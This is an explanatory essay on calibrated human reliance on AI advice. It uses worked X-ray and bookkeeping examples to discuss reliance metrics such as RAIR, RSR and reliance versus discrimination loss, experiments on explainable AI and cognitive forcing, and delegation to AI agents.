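Records of how often people follow a machine don't establish how often they should. The usual goal is calibrated reliance, also called appropriate reliance, which means relying on the machine where it is likely to be right and not where it is likely to be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reports one common definition, under which people rely appropriately if they agree with an AI system's correct recommendations and disagree with its incorrect ones. Fok and Weld add that the literature has not defined the term well.

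### Why matching the average is not enough

It may seem that someone whose program is right 80 percent of the time should follow 80 percent of its advice. Suppose a junior doctor has to decide whether each of 100 X-rays shows a fracture, and an AI program gives her correct advice on 80 of them. She knows how accurate it is, so she follows its advice 80 times and rejects it 20 times, choosing at random. On average, this is what happens:

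| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | 64 | 16 |
| She rejects it | 16 | 4 |

She makes the right choice in only 68 cases, the 64 where she follows good advice and the 4 where she rejects bad advice. In general, someone who follows a share q of the advice at random, when the advice is right with probability a, makes the right choice with probability

qa + (1 − q)(1 − a).

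When a is 0.8, this equals 0.2 + 0.6q, so she does best by following all of the advice, which makes her right 80 times. Her opinion of the program is perfectly accurate, but she can't use it to decide which advice to reject. To do better than 80, she needs to know something about the individual X-rays, which is what Lee and See's idea of resolution requires.

Whether she can know this depends on the kind of errors the program makes. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish random errors, which have no pattern, from systematic ones. If all the errors are random, the best policy is always to follow the person or the program, whichever is right more often. But if the program often mistakes the growth plates in children's bones for fractures, a doctor who notices this can be more careful with children's X-rays and trust the program with adults'.

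### Two measures of reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance by having people answer twice, first alone and then after seeing the AI's advice. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations.

They leave out the four combinations in which the first answer and the advice agree. If the doctor and the program both diagnose a broken bone and she keeps her answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the program or on herself. A simpler measure, the percentage of correct advice that people end up agreeing with, includes these cases, so people score higher for answers they would have given anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same four remaining outcomes.

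Two measures cover cases where a person's first answer and the AI's advice disagree. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong. Both range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the doctor now reads all 100 X-rays before she sees any advice.

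| First answer and advice | X-rays | What she does | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 |
| Both wrong | 5 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Only the program right | 30 | Switches on 21 | 21 |
| Only the doctor right | 15 | Keeps her answer on 6 | 6 |

Her RAIR is 21/30, or 0.70, and her RSR is 6/15, or 0.40. Her final accuracy is 77 percent, up from 65 percent on her own. But the program alone would have been right 80 percent of the time, so the hospital would do better without her if accuracy were all that mattered.

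Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. As long as the doctor keeps her answer whenever the program agrees with it, she does better than the program if

RSR × (cases where only she is right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where only the program is right).

The left side is 6, the number of wrong recommendations she corrects, and the right side is 9, the number of correct recommendations she rejects. For the left side to be larger, she would have had to keep her answer in at least 10 of the 15 cases where only she was right.

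This standard depends on the mix of cases as well as on her behavior. Suppose only the program had been right in 20 cases, only she had been right in 20, and both had been wrong in 10. With the same RAIR and RSR, she would have been right on 72 X-rays, compared with 70 for her or the program alone, so her reliance would have counted as appropriate. Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues warn against confusing reliance with the quality of decisions. This definition makes that easy to do, and RAIR and RSR are more informative than its verdict of appropriate or inappropriate.

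The RAIR and RSR are also easy to misread when researchers look at only one of them. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. The AI was right about half of these reviews, which the researchers had chosen to include many of its errors. Among people who got the advice without an explanation, the RAIR was 0.30 and the RSR was 0.72. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice.

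But an RSR of 0.72 means people switched to wrong advice 28 percent of the time, and they switched to right advice only slightly more often, 30 percent of the time. They seem to have been reluctant to change their answers whether the advice was right or wrong. A simple way to check for this is to add the two measures and subtract 1, which gives the difference between the two switching rates. The difference is about 0.02 for the people in the experiment and 0.10 for the doctor. It would be 0 for someone who followed advice at random and 1 for someone who always made the right choice.

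A single average can also hide a trade-off between the two measures. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with a higher RAIR but a lower RSR.

Asking people for a first answer changes the task. Once they have committed to an answer, they may be less willing to give it up, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered the RAIR in their experiment. Most users of such programs see the advice straight away, so the measures only approximate their behavior.

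### Following advice too often or in the wrong cases

A person can lose accuracy by following advice at the wrong rate or by following it in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo (not the Guo who modeled trust with Yang), Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the common definition of appropriate reliance mixes up these two problems and can lead to contradictions. If people do better with an AI's help than alone, but worse than the AI would by itself, they apparently follow it too little. Yet researchers who count the errors in such studies often find that most come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people follow it too much.

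Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability that the person follows the AI when it disagrees with their first answer. The doctor followed the program on 21 X-rays where it was right and 9 where it was wrong, so her reliance level is 30/45, or 67 percent.

To judge whether this is the right level, they imagine a rational decision-maker who knows the person's first answer, the advice and the information about the case. This ideal decision-maker picks whichever of the two answers has the better expected payoff, and on average achieves a payoff R. A second one is just as rational but has to follow the AI as often as the real person does, and achieves Rm. If the real person achieves B, the total loss has two parts:

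- reliance loss, R − Rm, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely;
- discrimination loss, Rm − B, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues then divide both losses by the improvement that an ideal decision-maker could make over whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. The payoff can weigh some errors more heavily than others. For example, a hospital might count a missed fracture as five times as bad as an unnecessary cast. Using payoffs also means that when two answers are almost equally likely to be right, the choice between them has little effect on the result.

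Suppose an ideal doctor could tell from each X-ray which answer was right. She would get 95 right, missing only the five where the real doctor and the program were both wrong, and she would follow the program in 30 of the 45 disagreements. The real doctor also followed it in 30, so her reliance loss is zero, and the whole 18-point gap between her score of 77 and the ideal 95 is discrimination loss. If she had followed the program in 30 disagreements chosen at random, she would have been right on 75 X-rays on average, so her judgment about individual cases gained her only about two.

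But a doctor who always knows which answer is right is too demanding a standard. Suppose the only useful clue is the patient's age. Of the 45 disagreements, 20 are about children, and the doctor is right in 12 of these. The other 25 are about adults, and the program is right in 22. An ideal doctor with only this clue would keep her own answer for children and follow the program for adults. She would get 84 cases right overall and follow the program in 25 of the 45 disagreements (56 percent).

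| What the ideal doctor can tell | Correct answers | Best reliance level | The real doctor's 67 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is right | 95 | 67% | Exactly right |
| Whether the patient is a child | 84 | 56% | Too high |
| Nothing | 80 | 100% | Too low |

In the second row, an ideal doctor who had to follow the program in 30 disagreements would choose five of those children at random and still be right on 83 X-rays on average. The real doctor's reliance loss is therefore only one point, while her discrimination loss is six. In the last row, she should have followed the program every time.

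The same behavior can thus be well calibrated, overreliant or underreliant, depending on what the person could have known. A researcher who concludes that people rely too much on an AI system should say what information those people had. This is hard with real cases because almost every one is different, and nobody can estimate how often the AI is right on a case that occurs only once. For their main results, Guo and colleagues use an upper bound that treats the outcomes in the data as predictable, so it counts unforeseeable errors as failures of discrimination. Reassuringly, they reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases together.

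Guo and colleagues used their method to reanalyze three earlier experiments. In one, from 2021, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission test questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were, and suspected that people relied on it too much. Guo and colleagues confirm that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but find that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

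In the second, Lai and Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' answers. Such an experiment can't show much about whether people and AI could do better together. In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. This is a reason for caution about Schemmer and colleagues' procedure, since asking for a first answer may bring people closer to the right reliance level than they would be in ordinary use.

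The two losses call for different remedies. If people follow an AI too often or too rarely in general, telling them how accurate it is may help. If they follow it in the wrong cases, they need help recognizing those cases. The distinction also matters when interpreting improvements in reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but found no evidence that they helped people tell correct from incorrect advice.

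Guo and colleagues admit that a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other. Their discrimination loss can't show whether a person misjudged the AI or herself. The doctor might not know that the program does badly on children, or she might not know that she does better on them. The method also assumes that the final answer is either the person's first answer or the AI's. That doesn't work for estimates, where someone might settle on a number between the two.

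Guo and colleagues also draw on Fok and Weld's distinction between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by its strategy. If the doctor follows the program on an adult's X-ray and the program turns out to be wrong, her RSR falls, even though following it was sensible. RAIR and RSR are therefore good measures of what happened, but less good measures of how well someone decided.

### Does the objection to calibration hold?

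In *Measures for explainable AI*, Hoffman and colleagues reject the idea of calibrating trust because it assumes that trust is a single state that develops toward "some single stable and ideal value." How much this objection matters depends on what researchers are measuring.

The objection works well against a global trust score. Suppose the doctor rates her trust in the program at 7 out of 10. No single rating could be right for both children and adults, because when the two disagree, the program is right 88 percent of the time about adults but only 40 percent of the time about children. The best rating would also change after an update that enabled the program to recognize growth plates.

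The experiment with hotel reviews gives some evidence for this. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to correct advice, but also less likely to resist incorrect advice. A designer who increases people's general trust may therefore improve one measure and worsen the other. Finding the ideal level of trust would only balance the two kinds of error, but people need to make fewer of both.

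The objection is weaker against Lee and See, whom Hoffman and colleagues cite for the metaphor. Lee and See's account doesn't require one stable value, because it allows trust to differ between functions and to change as the machine's capability changes. The objection applies better to researchers who use the word "calibration" but measure only overall trust.

It applies least to case-by-case measures of reliance. RAIR and RSR describe what people did, and don't depend on whether people have one kind of trust or seven. The best score on each is always 1, but this fixed ideal only means that making the right choice is always better. In Guo and colleagues' framework, the ideal level of reliance changes with the task, the information and the stakes.

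A weaker version of the objection still holds, because both measures combine cases from the whole study. The doctor may have switched to correct advice in only 6 of the first 15 cases where she should have, and then in all of the last 15. Her RAIR would be 0.70, the same as if she had started well and become careless. Researchers could calculate each measure separately for the start and end of a study, but they would need many more cases. An RSR of 0.40 from 15 cases is already compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.68.

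Like trust ratings, the measures leave out people's reasons for accepting or rejecting advice. If two doctors both work with children, one who rejects the program's advice because she recognizes a growth plate may have the same RSR as one who rejects it because she dislikes computers.

Hoffman and colleagues don't reject calibrated reliance. The 2013 article on active exploration for trusting was meant to promote both trust "calibration" (the article's quotation marks) and appropriate reliance. In *Measures for explainable AI*, they define appropriate reliance as knowing when to rely on a system's outputs and when not to. Knowing this takes more than a good score, which a person could get by luck. They also expect reliance to be appropriate once users have been able to explore how, when and why the AI fails. The disagreement is therefore about whether measuring and adjusting people's trust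 is a good way to reach calibrated reliance, and Hoffman and colleagues have the better case.

### Responsive machines and shared work

Others, now including John Lee, would replace calibration with a different goal. In *Trusting Automation* (2021), Erin Chiou and Lee argue that designers should support a process of trusting instead of maximizing or calibrating trust. They propose doing this by making automation responsive, so that it adjusts to the situation and to the goals of the people who work with it. Chiou and Lee think research on reliance pays too little attention to cooperation between people and machines.

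Suppose the operator of a pasteurization plant wants to heat the milk more slowly because a machine further down the line is jammed. She can only leave an unresponsive automatic controller on or switch it off, but a responsive one lets her enter information about the jam and then calculates a slower schedule. A measure of reliance that records only whether the controller was on would not capture this improvement.

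However, a program can be responsive without improving accuracy. If the program for reading X-rays changed its advice whenever the doctor objected, it would be extremely responsive, but she would be right 65 percent of the time, just as she was without it. Researchers tried to measure responsiveness in 2025. A good measure would have to distinguish adjustments that help people reach their goals from mere compliance.

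Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, two of Hoffman's co-authors on active exploration, start from interdependence, or what people and machines need from each other to do a job together. In coactive design, the method they published with colleagues in 2014, designers go through a task step by step and ask what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct. The doctor might need to be able to see which part of the bone led to the program's advice, predict that the program will have trouble with children, and tell it to ignore a growth plate.

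This gives designers much more to work with than a target level of trust, but they would still have to compare the doctor's answers with the truth to find out whether she makes better use of the redesigned program. RAIR and RSR would be a reasonable way to do that. So interdependence is better understood as a way to design for calibrated reliance than as a rival to it.

In their work on systemic trust among submariners, Dorton and colleagues consider the whole system that a person and a machine belong to, not just the pair. Submariners work as a crew, with procedures and instruments that can check one another, so the boat's safety depends only partly on whether one sailor relies on one machine.

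In the hospital example, suppose a senior radiologist reviews the 30 X-rays on which the doctor gave up her first answer to follow the program, and corrects 6 of the 9 errors among them. The final accuracy rises from 77 to 83 percent, which is better than the program alone. The doctor's RAIR and RSR have not changed, so a study of only her and the program would have missed the improvement. But she may read X-rays less carefully once she knows that somebody will check them, so it makes sense to measure both the results of the whole system and the reliance of the people in it.

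### Trusting the results, or dropping trust as a goal

The simulation researcher Andreas Tolk emphasizes trust in results. This is sensible when a result is easier to check than the machine that produced it. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two without trusting the program that solved it. But a doctor who uses a program to read scans can't tell from its answer whether a bone is broken, and a second scan would take time and money. When checking is slow or expensive, trust in a result usually comes from the machine's record or from knowing how the machine works.

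Matthew Bolton goes further and argues that trust should not be a design goal at all. There are good reasons to agree. Designers who aim for trust may end up with a program that is merely persuasive. Trust scores are also poor predictors of how much people depend on automation. And the calculations about the doctor and her X-rays didn't require asking her how much she trusted the program.

Trust may still be worth measuring as a cause of what people do. In the experiment with hotel reviews, it helped predict both correct and incorrect switching. Someone who distrusts a program may also refuse to open it, which leaves no cases for calculating RAIR or RSR. An interview or questionnaire could reveal why they refused. Bolton is right about the goal, but if researchers stopped measuring trust, they would find it harder to explain why people fail to reach a better one.

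### When there is no right answer to compare with

All the measures so far require someone to know which answer was right. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that many decisions don't meet this requirement. (Bidirectional alignment means that people and AI systems adjust to each other.) In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in thick fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one, and the hiker takes it. But that path has no trees to give shelter from the rain, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The advice was trustworthy and the hiker relied on it, but Benk and Sokol ask whether this was a good decision.

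They distinguish small worlds from large ones, a distinction that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, people can list their options and everything that might happen. They may know the probabilities, or they may have to find them out. In a large world, they can't make such a list and may not even be sure what they want. Savage thought it would be "ridiculous" to apply the theory of maximizing expected utility in large worlds.

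According to Benk and Sokol, trust calibration makes three assumptions that fail in large worlds. It assumes that someone can say whether the AI's output is correct, that the standard for correctness stays the same, and that the goals and options are already settled. They add that relying on advice is only one way to deal with uncertainty. The hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked somebody with more experience. They would like AI to help people choose an option, and also to help them work out how to decide and what their goals and options are.

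The hiking example is weaker than the argument it is meant to support. The tool gave the correct distance, and the hiker seems to have treated that as advice about safety. A hiker whose trust was calibrated in Lee and See's sense would have relied on the tool for distances and looked elsewhere for information about shelter. Their account covers this distinction under purpose and functional specificity.

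A better example is a woman who asks a chatbot whether to accept a job abroad. At first she leans toward declining because she wants to stay near her parents. After an hour of conversation she cares more about her career, and she takes the job. To calculate her RAIR or RSR, a researcher would need to know whether her first answer was wrong. It may have been right by the standards she had before the conversation, but it was wrong by the standards she had afterward. The chatbot helped change her standards, and she would use the new ones to judge its advice.

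Benk and Sokol apply this criticism to the framework of Guo and colleagues, which they say works well only when the decision problem is already settled. This is fair, because the X-ray calculations assumed that someone later found out which bones were broken and that all errors were equally bad. Guo and colleagues could count some errors as worse than others, but the hospital would first have to decide how much worse.

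The paper's claim is narrower than its title. Benk and Sokol say that trust is not irrelevant, and they accept calibration for small worlds but object to its use as a general method for all decisions with AI. They present no experiment and don't show that research on trust has kept people and AI systems from adjusting to each other. They also concede that it is hard to judge decisions by the quality of the process, because most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success.

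Large decisions also contain smaller questions that have answers. The woman may ask the chatbot how high rents are in the new city, whether her qualifications are valid there and how long the notice period in the contract is. Researchers could check each answer and see whether she relied on the right ones. This matters because a wrong rent figure could easily lead her to a choice she regrets. To assess the decision to move, they could ask whether she had considered other options and whether she still agreed with her reasons a year later. Even if she did, it would be hard to tell whether the chatbot had helped her find out what she wanted or had talked her into it.

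## Do explanations help people rely on AI when they should?

The junior doctor in the X-ray example lost accuracy mostly by following the program when it was wrong. If the program gave a reason for each diagnosis, she might notice when the reason was bad. A heat map over an X-ray, for example, can highlight the areas that most influenced a diagnosis. Researchers call programs that give reasons explainable AI (XAI), and the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded research on them.

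### The model behind the XAI program

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman and colleagues describe the program's hypothesis as a chain. Initial instruction gives the user a rough mental model, an understanding of what the system does and how. Good explanations satisfy the user and help refine this model. With a better model, the user performs better and trusts and relies on the system appropriately.

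By 2023, in *Measures for explainable AI*, they considered the chain "deficient for a variety of reasons" as a psychological model, but they still used it to decide what researchers should measure. They don't list the reasons there, but other parts of the article suggest some.

The chain has a fixed order, but people rarely understand a complex system after a single explanation, and they may not even know what they need to find out. Whether something counts as an explanation also depends on what the user already knows. A radiologist who sees a growth plate highlighted can tell why the diagnosis was wrong, but someone who has never heard of growth plates can't.

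People sometimes feel satisfied with an explanation even though their understanding is flawed. Too much detail can make them less curious, so they keep a mistaken mental model. A 1988 study of a simulated industrial process found that people can also perform well with a poor mental model.

An explanation can even make a person's mental model worse. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) reports an experiment in which 160 people made decisions with an AI system that explained its advice. When the advice was correct but the explanation was wrong, people picked up flawed reasoning and understood less well how to do the task afterward. A doctor given a correct diagnosis with a wrong explanation would agree with the diagnosis but learn faulty reasoning. A study that measured only her agreement would miss this harm.

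### Exploring with explanations

Hoffman and colleagues instead propose treating explanation as part of exploration. Users combine explanations with their own tests and experience to learn when they can rely on the system. The cautious user in Hoffman and colleagues' earlier example regains trust in an image classifier this way after it makes a bizarre error.

The doctor might go through the same steps. She is cautious until the heat map highlights several cracks that she had already noticed, which gives her some reason to trust the program. Then it diagnoses a fracture in the metal letter that marks the left side of the image. No human would make this error, so she stops believing any of its diagnoses. Later she looks at more heat maps and tries images with the letter in different places. The program makes the error only when the letter touches a bone, so she trusts it again on all other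 images.

Hoffman and colleagues call the doctor's mistrust in the middle of their example unjustified, which seems too strict. When she first sees the error, she can't know whether it is an isolated fault. The error also gives her reason to doubt that the program reads X-rays the way the earlier heat maps suggested. Her general mistrust becomes unjustified only if she keeps it after learning how limited the fault is.

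She learned more from the error than from the convincing heat maps. Suppose the program diagnoses 80 of 100 X-rays correctly, and its explanation looks convincing for 72 of those 80. If the explanation also looks convincing for 18 of the 20 wrong diagnoses, then 72 of the 90 convincing explanations accompany a correct diagnosis. That is 80 percent, the same as the program's overall accuracy, so a convincing explanation doesn't help her decide whether to follow the advice. If only 6 of the wrong diagnoses had a convincing explanation, the share would rise to 72 of 78, or 92 percent.

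To tell which kind of program she has, she has to see how it explains its wrong diagnoses, because its explanations of correct ones won't show the difference. This is a good reason for users to see failures at the limits of a program's competence. Hoffman and colleagues think such cases lead to appropriate reliance, but this is a hypothesis, and they report no experiment testing it.

### More trust, more agreement or better discrimination

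Researchers who say that explanations "work" may mean that people trust the AI more, agree with it more often, or get better at telling its right outputs from its wrong ones. Only the last of these helps people rely on the AI when they should.

Two kinds of explanation could change what the doctor does on the 45 X-rays where she and the program disagree:

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Total followed | Correct out of 100 |
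|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 21 of 30 | 9 of 15 | 30 | 77 |
| Persuasive explanation | 24 of 30 | 12 of 15 | 36 | 77 |
| Revealing explanation | 24 of 30 | 6 of 15 | 30 | 83 |

The persuasive explanation makes her agree with the program more often, and she might well say she trusts it more, but she is no more accurate. With the revealing explanation, she gets six more answers right while following the program just as often. A researcher who measured only agreement would wrongly prefer the persuasive explanation.

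In *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) advised researchers in explainable AI to measure how useful explanations are instead of how much trust they produce.

### Explanations that people can check

The experiment with law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed was part of a larger study of explanations, Bansal and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Some participants answered 20 of these questions, while others judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative. Each condition had about 100 people. Everyone except an unassisted group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. After each item, participants learned whether they had been right.

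On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent when the AI also highlighted the words that most influenced its answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone in any of the three tasks.

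On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as the persuasive explanation did for the doctor. On the book reviews, though, explanations improved accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes in that task were easy to spot.

They also tried showing arguments for the AI's two most likely answers whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but those who doubted its answer still had to find a better one, and final accuracy did not improve significantly.

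Few participants seem to have used the explanations to look for errors. In a sample of comments the researchers analyzed, only 17 people, about 5 percent, described checking the AI's reasoning this way. Another 29 said the highlights helped them read faster.

For the law questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. A chatbot can also produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer, so these arguments are probably closer than the highlighted words to what people now see when they use language models. But chatbot users can ask follow-up questions, which might expose a weak argument or produce another persuasive one.

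Explanations may work better when they make errors easy to see. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. In the first, the AI recommended one of four exits and was right 80 percent of the time. Some people saw only the recommended exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

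In easy and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not change how often people accepted wrong recommendations, though Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a benefit in the medium ones. In the hardest mazes, people accepted wrong recommendations less often when the path was highlighted, and in an exploratory analysis, they also solved more mazes correctly. They seem to have become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but each person saw only about three wrong recommendations there.

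They explain the result by the effort of checking. Suppose solving a hard maze takes three minutes, and following a highlighted path takes 20 seconds. Someone willing to spend a minute to avoid an error will check the path but won't solve the maze. An easy maze takes perhaps 15 seconds to solve, so she doesn't need the path.

The mazes were designed so that anyone who followed the path could see the error. The doctor's heat map is harder to check because she has to know what a growth plate looks like to see that the program has mistaken one for a fracture. Explanations may therefore help experts more than they help most participants in experiments. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of 22 studies used people without expertise in the task.

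Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* that people have difficulty comparing an opaque prediction with their own domain knowledge, and they report better performance with explanations. Their result is a reason not to assume that findings from beer reviews also hold in hospitals.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

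People may also ignore an explanation that would have revealed an error. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing," designing the interface so that people have to think before they accept advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

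Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the cognitive forcing conditions, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them. The results for choosing the ingredient were:

| | No AI | Shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

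When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing increased correct choices by 0.66 standard deviations and reduced overreliance by 0.36. Both effects are moderate. Yet people working without AI did much better on the same questions. Overall accuracy was nearly identical in the two AI groups.

Six of the 24 questions that counted had wrong suggestions, so these averages can be used to estimate how often people followed correct ones. They did so about 72 percent of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately and 67 percent with cognitive forcing. The gap between how often people followed correct and wrong suggestions was therefore about 8 percentage points when they saw the suggestion immediately and 19 with cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing seems to have helped people tell correct suggestions from wrong ones, but because the AI was usually right, following its correct suggestions slightly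 less often canceled most of the benefit.

This improvement didn't show up in people's trust in the AI, which they rated 3.9 out of 5 on average when they saw its suggestions immediately and 3.7 with cognitive forcing. The difference wasn't significant. Both groups received explanations, so the experiment supports making people think but doesn't show whether the explanations helped.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) combines the two ideas by leaving part of the explanation for the user to work out. In two experiments with 474 people in total, participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. They received no explanation, a partial one or a full one. The paper recommends partial explanations where reducing overreliance is especially important, as in medical diagnosis. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from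 explanations, so a design that helps on average may not help other users much.

In their review, Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the designs that improved appropriate reliance, but list explanations based on examples or on influential features as having no effect. The review sorts results by direction without combining their sizes, so it can't show how large the benefits are.

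### Telling people about a model's limitations

A designer could also tell users in advance where the AI is weak. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom had no medical expertise. Participants looked at 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. They rated how much they trusted each prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy.

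The five groups received different introductions. One saw no examples, one saw examples of confident predictions, one saw unconfident ones, and one saw both. The fifth group also saw both, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's prediction a lot.

Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and measures of the AI's performance, such as its accuracy. The group that learned about the limitation differed from the group without examples on only some of these comparisons. The researchers call the effect reliable in their summary but inconsistent in their discussion, and "inconsistent" better describes these mixed results. The introductions made no reliable difference to ratings on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers accounted for people's earlier attitudes.

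The limitation was also a poor guide to individual cases. If small changes to a picture can alter the prediction, people have reason to trust all the predictions a little less, but they can't tell which ones are wrong. The doctor's discovery about the metal letter is more useful because she can see whether the letter touches a bone.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each person saw one of five sets of cases, and the sets explained about 31 percent of the variation in how well calibrated their trust ratings were, while the introductions added only about 3 percent. But some of this gap comes from the way they measured calibration. Suppose everyone rates their trust at 70, and the AI is right 60 percent of the time in one set and 70 percent in another. People who saw the first set are 10 points off and people who saw the second are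 exactly right, even though nobody has noticed any difference. The sets explained about 6 percent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introductions added about 5 percent.

They found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. This is only weak evidence against learning from experience, because their statistical models of change over time did not give reliable estimates. Participants also never saw the true diagnoses, so they couldn't know which predictions were failures and had little chance to go through the steps in Hoffman and colleagues' example. The study measured judgments but not decisions, so it can't show whether anyone would have relied on the AI more appropriately.

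Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) report in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* that people and AI performed better together when people received explanations of the AI's weaknesses. This supports telling users about failures, but it doesn't show that users need to discover them themselves.

### Feedback and time

Learning from failures requires feedback, and most experiments on human-AI decisions don't provide it. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analyzed 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They measured synergy, which is how much better people and AI did together than the better of the two did alone, in standard deviations. A negative value means the combination did worse.

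| | Results | Average synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn whether to believe them. This fits Hoffman and colleagues' view well, but none of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The interval for the effect of explanations with feedback also includes zero.

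In the experiment with beer reviews, people received both explanations and feedback, and they did better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone. But they did just as well when they saw the AI's confidence without an explanation. Positive synergy in a study with explanations therefore doesn't mean that the explanations caused it.

Feedback can also change how much people rely on an AI overall without helping them recognize its errors. One participant in the beer review experiment, where the AI was named Marvin, got several answers wrong and then "just switched to going with Marvin's recommendation every time." This is sensible for someone less accurate than the AI, but it rules out catching the AI's mistakes.

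Very few of these studies could have observed trusting as a process. The typical study had one session, with no practice and no feedback, and the median number of trials was 30. Only 10 of the 74 gave feedback in any condition, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial. Berger and colleagues also analysed available trial-by-trial data from three studies and found that people learned to follow a more accurate AI when they had informative signals. Raees and Papangelis likewise say that how reliance develops over time is under-explored.

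Thirty trials are enough to see some learning about common errors, since an AI that is right 80 percent of the time will make about six errors, but they are far too few to see learning about rare ones. If an error that no human would make occurs once in 200 cases, only about 14 percent of participants will see one in 30 trials, and those who see it near the end will have no time to find out what caused it.

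## What does calibrated reliance require when an AI agent does the work?

In most of the experiments described so far, people received one recommendation at a time and decided whether to follow it. An AI agent carries out a whole task by taking many actions, such as opening files, running code or sending emails. Delegating a task to an agent is also a form of reliance, but the person makes only a few decisions, each covering many actions.

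Suppose a bookkeeper looks after ten small shops and asks an agent to close their books every month. For each shop, the agent matches payments to invoices, corrects the records and emails customers who haven't paid. The bookkeeper chooses the scope of the task, such as only this month's invoices, and sets the agent's permissions so that it can read a shop's bank account but can't make payments. She also chooses when to check its work, perhaps just before the emails go out. Otherwise she sees only a summary.

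RAIR and RSR, the two measures of reliance on advice, don't fit this situation, because the bookkeeper doesn't work out her own answer first for most invoices and never sees what the agent did with them. Calibrated reliance here has to mean leaving the agent alone where it is likely to succeed and restricting or checking it where it is likely to fail. Timing also matters, because she can't take back a reminder sent to a customer who paid last week the way she could reject bad advice.

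A user may trust an agent to read her bank accounts but not to make payments. If she sets that limit as a permission instead of relying on her own caution, the software can enforce it even when she is careless.

The bookkeeper's knowledge of the agent can also go out of date suddenly. If the provider replaces the underlying model, the agent may get better at matching payments and worse at keeping to this month's invoices. Its competence envelope has changed, but her screen looks the same. The pharmacist in the earlier example saw every dose after her program's update, whereas the bookkeeper may not learn of a problem until a customer complains.

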